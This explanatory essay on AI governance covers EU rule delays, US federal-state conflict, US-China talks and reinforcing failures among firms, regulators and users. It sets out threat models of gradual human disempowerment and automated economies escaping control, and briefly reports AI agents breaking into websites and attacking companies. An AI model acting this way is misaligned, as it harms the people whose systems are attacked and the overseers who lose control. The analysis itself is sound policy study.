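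### When it is right to wait

Governments may have good reason to regulate AI slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

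Whether a government should regulate now or wait depends partly on how much harm would occur in the meantime. In an invented example, a rule would cost the economy 10 and be hard to repeal. There is a 50 percent chance that the danger it addresses is real, and if so, doing nothing would cost 30 over several years, 6 of it in the first year. A government that acts now can expect to gain 5 (0.5 × 30 − 10). A government that waits a year, learns the truth and acts only if the danger is real can still prevent 24 of the 30, so it can expect to gain 7 (0.5 × (24 − 10)). Waiting is therefore better, but if 20 of the 30 came in the first year, the expected gain from waiting would fall to zero and acting now would be better.

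Delay makes sense when a rule is hard to undo, the early harm is small and the government will learn something in the meantime, but it is a poor choice when it risks an irreversible disaster. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) made a version of the argument for delay about the AI Act. The industry association wanted to remove the time pressure caused by missing standards, so that legislators could assess whether the Act works in practice. But legislators can learn little about how a duty works before it applies.

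Waiting can also become a collective action problem. The first government to try a rule suffers the consequences if the rule is flawed, while the others learn from the results without taking that risk. If every government waits for another to go first, none of them learns how well the rule works.

### Harms that no agency owns

Suppose a town that has lost its call centres asks the authorities for help. The labour inspectorate finds that every employer gave proper notice. The competition authority finds no cartel, because the employers never spoke to one another. The data protection authority finds no misuse of personal data. All three may be right, but the town's shops still close because the laid-off workers have less to spend.

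Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains why the law tends to miss some kinds of harm. Individual harm is a wrong done to one identifiable person, such as someone the police stop because a biased facial recognition system misidentified them. Collective harm is the sum of such wrongs across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, in this case living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people whose faces the system never scanned.

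European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why this often fails for AI. People may not know that a system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). The harm to each person may be too small to be worth a lawsuit (the "threshold problem"). If a tool costs a million people $20 each and suing costs $2,000, no individual has a financial reason to sue, even though the total loss is $20 million. People may also agree to a practice because they gain from it, even though it harms others (the "egocentrism problem"). Someone who shares personal data in exchange for a free app may help a political campaign manipulate other voters.

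Smuha adds that societal harm often builds up through repetition and becomes visible only later, so an inspector who examines one use of one system may find nothing wrong. In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) give the example of ID.me, a facial identification service for people claiming unemployment benefits in the United States. In the three weeks after it was introduced, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 percent. Some of the people who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were entitled to the money. One man went without benefits for months because the software didn't recognise his face and he couldn't reach a human. Thomas and Bartolo also count the hours the public spent on hold and the loss of trust in public services, which no individual claim would cover. But better staffing at one service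 could have prevented much of this societal harm, so it is not a collective action problem.

In *Collective Societal Risks*, a paper from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, adviser Heidi Lund argues that EU rules take effect mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, whereas many lawful ranking and recommendation systems can together change how people behave and how markets work. Responsibility for these effects is split among several authorities. Lund thinks better data access and stronger enforcement of existing laws would help, and does not call for new legislation.

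The AI Act's latest amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), supports Lund's diagnosis. It lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, which are all faults of individual systems. A hiring tool could be free of them and still reject the same applicants at every employer that uses it, as in the study of 156 employers that shared one vendor.

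Agencies have little incentive to fill such gaps. One that investigates a harm across several sectors pays for the whole investigation, while all the agencies benefit from the findings. The four developers who would not pay for a shared safety method faced the same public good problem. Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office will generally be the sole supervisor of a system if the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. That may prevent conflicting decisions about one product, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing the combined effects of many products.

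Smuha's concept would not cover every harm that falls between agencies either. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and a lawful layoff may not count. The call-centre town would need an agency that can act even though nobody has done anything wrong.

### Europe's postponed duties

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) describes what the Commission had originally proposed. Legislators accepted some of it and softened other parts:

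| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification | Duties start 6 months after standards or other support tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | Duties start 12 months after such tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
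| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies lose their duty to ensure it; governments promote it instead | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems in high-risk fields that their providers consider low-risk | No registration | Simpler registration |
| Marking AI-generated content | 6 more months for systems already on sale | 4 more months |

The amendment postponed parts of the Act but added a ban on AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

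#### The case for unready standards

The official reason for the new dates is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late. In the preamble, legislators say this jeopardised the duties' effective start and risked significantly raising companies' costs. Niestadt reports that consultations had found the same delays, and that small-business groups wanted standards and guidance in place before the duties began. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, it has to work out for itself what counts as compliance and may later find that it was wrong. Even a government with no competitors would therefore have had good reason to postpone the duties.

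But late standards explain only part of the package. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, a duty that did not depend on the missing standards. The new dates accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Legislators relaxed the staff duty mainly because they considered it a burden on smaller companies and unsuited to some kinds of business.

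Late standards also don't explain why the dates became fixed. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been ready earlier. Fixed dates make planning easier, and CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for these same two dates. But they also give companies the full delay even if the late standards, the official reason for it, are ready in early 2027.

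#### The case for competition

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, describes simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness". EU leaders had asked for more simplification for the same reason, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential report that heavy regulation puts European companies at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that competition helped to put the AI Act on the list of laws to simplify. It is weaker evidence that competition influenced the new dates, which the slides attribute to late standards and late national authorities.

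The United States also applied pressure. The Irish Times reports that a senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. EU officials worried that provoking Trump could lead to a trade war or the loss of intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. This differs from the example of jurisdictions A and B, where a strict government loses investment because companies prefer a lax one. Here another government might punish the strict one, which would then have reason to give way even if no company planned to leave.

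Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that critics thought Europe was caving in to large technology companies. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that an official defended the package when the Commission announced it, saying that "simplification is not deregulation". The postponement covers the Act's high-risk duties but not its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, many of whom are American. If American pressure alone had decided the matter, one might have expected those duties to be postponed first.

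A weaker rule also might not bring the economic gains that governments hope for. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that looser rules could strengthen foreign technology companies, which already dominate many European markets. The Commission did not separately assess the impact of the AI proposal, arguing that the changes were technical, so there is no official comparison of the expected gains with the protection lost.

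On this evidence, unready standards are enough to explain why the EU postponed the duties, while competition and American pressure help explain why it cut other burdens at the same time. A further postponement would be a better test, because the official reason could not explain it if the standards were ready well before December 2027.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the same executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

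Trump's order made three arguments against state AI laws. It said that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and that companies would have to follow up to fifty different sets of rules. It also questioned the merits of some of the rules, objecting that a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms might force models to give false answers. The argument about differing rules would hold even if China had no AI industry. But it supports uniform rules rather than weak ones, since a single federal law as strict as the strictest state's would also solve the problem.

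The conflict also suggests that competition among the states has not simply driven standards down. If developers could avoid a strict state's rules by moving to a lax one, the federal government would have less reason to overrule the strict state. A company that moves its head office out of California still can't easily give up its customers there, and may find it cheaper to follow California's rules across the country. Overruling the states would spare companies the cost of complying, but it would also end experiments that could show other states and Congress whether a rule works.

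On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies differ on what he said next. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), and the Associated Press, in Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), both have "globalist" instead of "robust", which makes "globalist" more likely. The wording affects whether he was opposing American laws as well or mainly international ones.

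AFP links this position to competition, noting that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. That explanation fits a rule the Commerce Department issued days before the speech to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule shows that the administration does not oppose all regulation, and a government trying to stay ahead of China might well regulate China's suppliers while leaving its own developers alone. An alleged spying affair involving the chipmaker Nvidia had also strengthened calls in Congress for tighter controls, so competition was not the only influence on the rule.

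### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this.

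How much such talks can achieve depends on whether the governments face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a coordination problem, a channel for reporting incidents could help by letting each government learn sooner what has gone wrong on the other side. Spoken promises would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

Trump's statements are mixed evidence that fear of falling behind China is what keeps the United States from regulating AI. Reuters reported early in November that Trump did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. This suggests a government that would accept limits if its rival did. A few weeks later, Trump ruled out globalist regulation in any form. Yet a government held back only by fear of its rival should want an international rule, as long as it could check that the rival obeyed, because only such a rule would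 bind both. If Trump meant the second statement literally, that fear cannot be the whole explanation. The administration may also doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty on China, expect to win the race, or think that most AI rules do more harm than good. An agreement with good inspections would address the first of these objections but not the other two.

China's motives are no easier to judge. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call for human control of AI. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that Xi also asked countries at the summit to keep trade and technology development open. At the time, the United States was restricting China's access to chips. China might be calling for cooperation because it fears AI accidents or because it wants the chip restrictions lifted.

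AFP names some dangers that neither government has reason to want: attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and AI agents that act out of control. It named them after OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal. An agreement to report such incidents would do little to reduce either country's lead. Limits on how fast their developers may advance would reduce it much more, and neither government has announced any.

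## How the problems of firms, regulators and users reinforce one another

When governments hesitate to limit AI developers, each developer has to decide how careful to be without a rule that binds its rivals. If one releases models faster, officials have less time to study each model, so rules stay weak and careful developers are at a greater disadvantage. Problems among firms, regulators or users can worsen problems in the other groups, and a remedy that would work within one group may fail because of pressure from another.

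The evidence for these links varies. The table labels a link "observed" if someone has recorded it in real behaviour, "modelled" if it follows from the assumptions of a formal model, and "conjectured" if people have argued for it without either kind of support.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Faster releases give regulators less time to gather evidence | Observed, in one developer's account |
| Weak rules make restraint costlier for a careful developer | Modelled, and one developer has given it as a reason |
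| Users reward the developer that releases fastest | Partly observed; any effect on safety is conjectured |
| Automation shrinks the tax base | Modelled, as a share of the economy |
| Displaced workers lose bargaining power, so governments feel less pressure to act | Conjectured |

### Faster models and weaker rules

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of misuse was low. It supported a laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. This is one company's account of one kind of risk, and the results might have been ambiguous even without newer models.

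Fast releases also weaken the argument for waiting to regulate, though they leave officials with less evidence to justify acting. In the earlier example, a government expected to gain 5 by acting at once and 7 by waiting a year, because it would learn from a year's research whether the danger was real. Suppose the research has only an even chance of still applying to the models on sale when it ends. If it doesn't apply, the government knows no more than before and can expect to gain only 2, because a year of possible harm has passed. Averaged over both cases, waiting is worth 4.5, which is less than the 5 expected from acting at once.

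Weak rules in turn affect developers. Anthropic named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for changing its policy. A company that wants looser commitments has an interest in blaming governments, so Anthropic's statement is only moderate evidence that the political climate contributed to the change. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises a company won't fulfill.

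### A trap with three parties

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model how users, developers and regulators depend on one another. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers can pay extra to make it safe, and regulators can pay for enforcement. Members of each group copy peers who are doing better.

Let *x* be the share of users who adopt, *z* the share of regulators who enforce, *u* the penalty for an unsafe developer and *c* the extra cost of safety. A developer benefits from safety only if *uxz* is larger than *c*, so even a severe penalty has little effect if few regulators enforce the rules. If the penalty is 1.5 and the extra cost of safety is 0.5, more than a third of regulators must enforce them, even when every user adopts.

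In the basic version of the model, regulators get the same funding whether they enforce or not, so none of them gains by enforcing. A government could reward them for catching unsafe developers, but the reward disappears once most developers are safe. Public agencies have legal duties and may not behave this way, but Alalawi and colleagues are thinking partly of private audit firms that do this work for governments and have profits to protect.

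The result is better if users can see how well regulators do their job and adopt AI only where enforcement is good. Adoption then brings in funding for the regulators who enforce. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, put numbers on this version. With their figures for cheap enforcement, and no reward for catching unsafe developers, the payoffs are:

| Situation | Users | Developers | Regulators |
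|---|---|---|---|
| Users adopt, developers build safely, regulators enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, except that this group alone changes its choice | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Users stay away, developers skip safety, regulators do not enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, except that this group alone changes its choice | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three groups prefer the first situation to the third, but no group gains by changing alone in either one. This is a coordination failure across all three levels. A developer that invests in safety while nobody enforces the rules loses 0.5, because cautious users still stay away. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, even the first situation is no longer stable, because each regulator would lose 1 by enforcing the rules.

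The good outcome requires users to wait to adopt AI until enforcement is good, but few seem to do so. People adopted AI in large numbers while governments were still writing the rules. Most users also can't judge a regulator's work, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a fourth group to the model, commentators who investigate developers or regulators and publish what they find.

Buscemi and colleagues had language models play firms, regulators and users for a single round, and the result depended on the model. Cautious users encouraged safe development and enforcement when GPT-4o played the roles, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. The results are therefore better evidence about the two models than about real regulators.

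### Whether users reward speed

A developer has more reason to hurry if users switch to whatever is newest. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three months of daily usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and programmers reach many companies' models. People took up improved models quickly, and usage levelled off within a few weeks of release. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of OpenRouter's traffic, found a similar pattern among models that anyone can download. One newcomer went from no usage to substantial usage within a quarter, while models that stopped improving tended to lose ground.

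New models didn't always draw users away from competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users mainly from Anthropic's previous model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new usage without taking much from competitors. Popular apps used several companies' models at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed ahead of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage, although it cost more and scored lower on a coding benchmark. This may be partly because Google at first limited how much people could use its model.

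A developer that releases a better model can therefore gain users fast, but one that falls behind for a few months may keep many of its own. This makes caution less of a disadvantage than it would be if the newest model took the whole market. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and neither study measured whether faster developers did less safety work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for neglecting the social context of AI development. One open question it lists is when users' trust and adoption would speed up a risky race and when they would slow it.

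### Taxes, bargaining power and the pressure to act

Most European governments tax work more heavily than capital, so they can end up collecting a smaller share of income when automation shifts it from workers to owners of capital. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of an economy's income and pay 40 percent of that in tax, while owners of capital receive the rest and pay 20 percent. The government collects 32 percent of all income. If automation reduces the workers' share to 55 percent, the government collects 31 percent. If the economy also grows by 12 percent, tax revenue rises by only about 8.5 percent.

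Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how automation affects output and government budgets, using a model fitted to the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines and software rises by 5 percentage points in private firms and 2.5 points in public services. If governments expand health care and education as much as people want, output grows by 12 percent and the budget deficit widens by nearly 1 percent of output. If governments keep these services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. But if foreign investors supply all the extra capital, the deficit widens even when services stay at their present level, because much of the new income leaves the country.

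Whether moderate automation strains budgets therefore depends on how far governments expand public services and on who owns the new capital. Everyone in the model has a job and wages rise, and the main results assume that benefits grow in line with the economy. Heavy job losses, which the model doesn't cover, would add to the strain.

The political effect is harder to establish. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living off taxes on AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as some governments living off oil have done. It recommends introducing a tax on AI before that happens. The comparison is loose. Saudi Arabia, one of the paper's examples, spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. How a government treats people whose taxes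 it doesn't need may depend on the institutions it already has.

Parliamentary speeches give some idea of the pressure so far. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent were about encouraging adoption and investment, 21.8 percent about regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent about training, and only 2.3 percent about compensation, such as unemployment insurance. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favour adoption.

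These figures show weak demand for compensation among politicians, but they don't show that displacement weakened it, since few people have yet lost their jobs to AI. Fear of displacement may even increase the pressure on governments. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that, in the British part of a four-country survey, workers who believed more strongly that AI would replace their jobs tended to support redistribution more. The relationship was small and held only for some workers, such as those who valued their job mainly for the community it gave them.

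### How strong a loop has to be

Problems that reinforce one another do not always get out of control. Suppose one developer cuts a month of testing, and weaker rules and worried rivals then lead to a further cut of half a month, then a quarter of a month, and so on. The cuts add up to two months. If each cut is *g* times the one before, and *g* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first cut. At *g* = 0.9, the total is ten times the first cut. If *g* is 1 or more, the cuts continue until something outside the loop stops them.

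Resistance matters a great deal when the loop is strong. If public protest lowered *g* from 0.9 to 0.6, the total would fall from ten months to two and a half. Nobody has measured anything like *g* for AI. Accounts of people gradually losing control in effect assume that it is high and stays high, while several of their critics expect people to lower it as the harm grows.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

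In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some processes tend to happen regardless of which people, companies or machines carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

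Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies that produce faster and more cheaply drive out those that don't.
2. As AI improves, companies become faster and cheaper by handing it more of their work and decisions.
3. If one company, profession or government holds back, another takes over its part in the process.
4. Correcting any one of them will therefore not keep people in control. Someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure or give the parties better ways to cooperate.

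Critch illustrates the third premise by telling one story in several versions. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them. The economies of those countries boom, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. Every version ends with human extinction. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says it directs attention to the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, rather than the conduct of particular firms.

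These versions make the premise easier to understand, but they are not evidence for it, because Critch chose how they end. The premise is false wherever restraint by one party leads others to hold back too, as can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's race model when the leader slows down. The restaurant example also offers some hope, since walkers who keep going only because they expect the others to can all change direction at once.

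### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) later used a version of this story in its classification of large-scale harms from AI. It sorts harms by who is accountable, and calls cases where no single group is accountable "diffusion of responsibility". A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

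In the story, software replaces managers, then engineers, and eventually almost everyone. Life improves at first, because goods get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and freight increasingly trade with one another. By the time people agree that these companies are using up land, water and air that humans need, they depend on them too much to shut them down safely. Critch and Russell explain the outcome in four steps:

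1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Competition leads companies to hand control to AI and to prefer automated trading partners, which close deals faster.
3. People can't agree on when to slow this down, or by how much.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

Critics commenting on Critch's post asked why companies would behave like this if their AI managers truly served the shareholders. They argued that shareholders need air and water too, and that an honest AI manager would explain the danger to the board. Critch replied that the boards would give up control themselves. An AI manager that keeps consulting its board makes better decisions from the board's point of view, but the company loses business to faster rivals. So each board tells its AI manager to stop consulting it, while wishing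 the other boards wouldn't do the same.

Critch added that AI can serve its owners more or less well, and that small shortfalls can multiply. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what a board wanted, and nobody corrected the errors along the way, only about 37 percent would be left. A board that reviewed the results once a year and could still replace its AI manager would keep much more. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether competition would stop boards from correcting the errors.

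### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's stories leave open why companies and governments serve people in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of a paper better known as *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from that question:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and participation.
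2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Companies, governments and individuals that replace people with AI gain an advantage, so others do the same.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people lose the leverage that came from being needed. Workers whom nobody employs can't strike.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another. A company that no longer needs workers can still spend money on shaping the law, for example.
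6. Eventually people may be unable to regain control.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. The first premise is plausible but leaves much unresolved, because people also influence institutions through votes, property and purchases. The argument holds only if these formal powers weaken when people's work loses its value.

#### People still own the companies and vote

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) objects that if AI did all the work without being paid, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. He adds that if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

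Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. Davidson thinks it much less likely that even they would lose control, unless the AI systems fail to do what people want. This is an objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to a call-centre worker who owns no shares.

In a reply to Davidson's essay, Kulveit wrote that property and tax revenue depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. Another reply compared a worker, who can still earn a living after losing their savings, with a pensioner, who may have nothing after losing their pension.

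Kulveit also doubted that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it. But another participant pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. The example fits an open struggle for control better than a gradual loss that people fail to notice.

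#### AI could warn people and help them agree

Davidson also argues that if AI told the truth, leaders would know they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the people who run them deal with one another repeatedly, so they could reach an agreement and use AI to help keep it.

An adviser that all sides trust could be enough to end a coordination failure. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an honest AI adviser serving one developer would still advise it to race. AI could make it easier to monitor rivals or draft a binding agreement, but the developers would still have to accept the limits.

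In the replies to Davidson's essay, one participant added that the parties would have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating. Some leaders might also accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and left AI in charge afterwards. Davidson himself tries to strengthen the opposing case by describing a world in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Those who insist on the truth use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

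The number of parties who must agree also matters. Davidson counts the leaders of the main developers and states, perhaps a few dozen people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers everyone who uses AI to compete, and concludes that stopping that use would be far harder than pausing AI development. An agreement among developers would help only before the most dangerous systems exist or while a few companies still control them.

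#### Societies have regained control before

Davidson thinks it may be better to deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Critch and Russell themselves mention the encouraging precedent of lead in food, which governments now control through testing and regulation even though small amounts damage health too slowly for anyone to notice at a single meal. But Critch and Russell also note that the tobacco industry was hard to regulate for many years, and that the oil industry still is.

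Past successes are weaker evidence if AI takes away the means people used to achieve them. When workers won safer factories, they could stop production, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would have to act while institutions still needed them, possibly before the harm was obvious.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would wait so long. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe societies that move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also organise, resist and change their minds about a technology, and countries adopt it at different speeds. There are already signs of such resistance. More than a fifth of the responses that Chueri and Törnberg counted in parliaments were about regulation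 or restriction, and OpenAI paused part of its training after its models attacked other companies. But a sudden attack is easier to notice than a slow loss of influence, and Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposition would be.

He does not expect the resistance to be orderly either. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in the way a society works, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and not necessarily by its arrival. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may turn against governments and employers years before AI could do the work, just as depositors who expect their bank to fail can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money.

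## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

Workers who lose their jobs to AI, or expect to, usually want someone to be held responsible. Responsibility is difficult to assign when many companies caused the harm together and none of them meant to. It helps to ask first what each company knew, because there are several ways to cause harm without intending it.

| Harm is | Example | Common moral view | Common legal view |
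|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | An employer closes a call centre to punish staff for joining a union | Wrong | Often illegal |
| Foreseen | It closes the call centre to save money, knowing that local shops will lose trade | Acceptable if the reason is good enough and the harm is not out of proportion | Lawful unless the closure breaks some other rule |
| Foreseeable | It never thinks about the shops, though a moment's thought would have been enough | Careless | Negligence, but only if it had a duty to protect the shops |
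| Unforeseeable | The chatbot that replaces the staff fails in a way no known test could have found | Not blameworthy | No negligence, though some laws on defective products apply without fault |

The phrase "without malicious intent" covers the last three rows. Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between the first two rows matters. Many think a pilot may bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten the enemy. Others think only the consequences count.

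The most serious AI harms fall between the second and third rows, because developers foresee a risk of harm but not a certainty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In criminal law, knowingly taking a substantial risk without good justification is recklessness. So the argument is mostly about whether the risk is justified. A common justification is that if one company stopped, less careful ones would carry on.

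### When one company's restraint changes nothing

Suppose each of a town's 21 call centres replaces 50 workers with AI and saves $70,000 by doing so. For every 200 jobs the town loses, one shop closes, at a cost of $400,000. The town loses 1,050 jobs and five shops. The closures cost $2 million, while the call centres save $1.47 million in total. If one call centre kept its workers, the town would still lose 1,000 jobs and the same five shops. This is true of each call centre, so it is hard to see what any of the managers has done wrong to the shopkeepers. Philosophers call this the "no difference" problem.

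Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Any two of the call centres could have saved one shop by both holding back, so each belongs to such a group.

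Shelly Kagan gave a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A manager who has no idea what the other call centres will do has a one in four chance of pushing the total past the next multiple of 200. The expected cost to the shops is therefore a quarter of $400,000, or $100,000, which is more than the $70,000 saved. So even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to hold back. But the argument depends on the manager not knowing what the others will do. If the manager knows that exactly 20 others are cutting 50 jobs each, the chance is zero.

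Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that some harms have no sharp threshold. A high street can become run-down without any one lost customer making it so. Even where there is a threshold, the chance of crossing it may be too small to outweigh the benefit of acting. Nefsky has also criticised answers that rest on belonging to a group, because they don't explain the point of holding back if it does nothing to prevent the harm. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argued that an act can help prevent a harm without being decisive, as long as the outcome isn't already settled. One call centre's restraint helps in this sense, because then only one more has to hold back to save a shop. If the other 20 have already dismissed their staff for good, its restraint can't help the shops.

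The excuse that one's own restraint would make no difference is weaker for a leading AI developer, which has only a few rivals, than for one employer among thousands. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a careful developer's pause would let the least careful ones set the pace. But in Gan's model of three AI companies, when one slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown can lead its rival to slow down too. A developer can't claim that its restraint would achieve nothing just because it would achieve less than it hoped.

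### Many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear within an organisation. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought each official should answer for what they contributed and knew. He opposed blaming only the person at the top or the whole organisation equally, and he rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same.

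Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had faults, but the manufacturer had also removed the mechanical safety locks of earlier models and was slow to believe reports of injuries. Nissenbaum argued that each contributor is no less accountable because there are many others, and favoured making producers pay for such harm even without proof of fault.

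People are also less likely to act when they think others could. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

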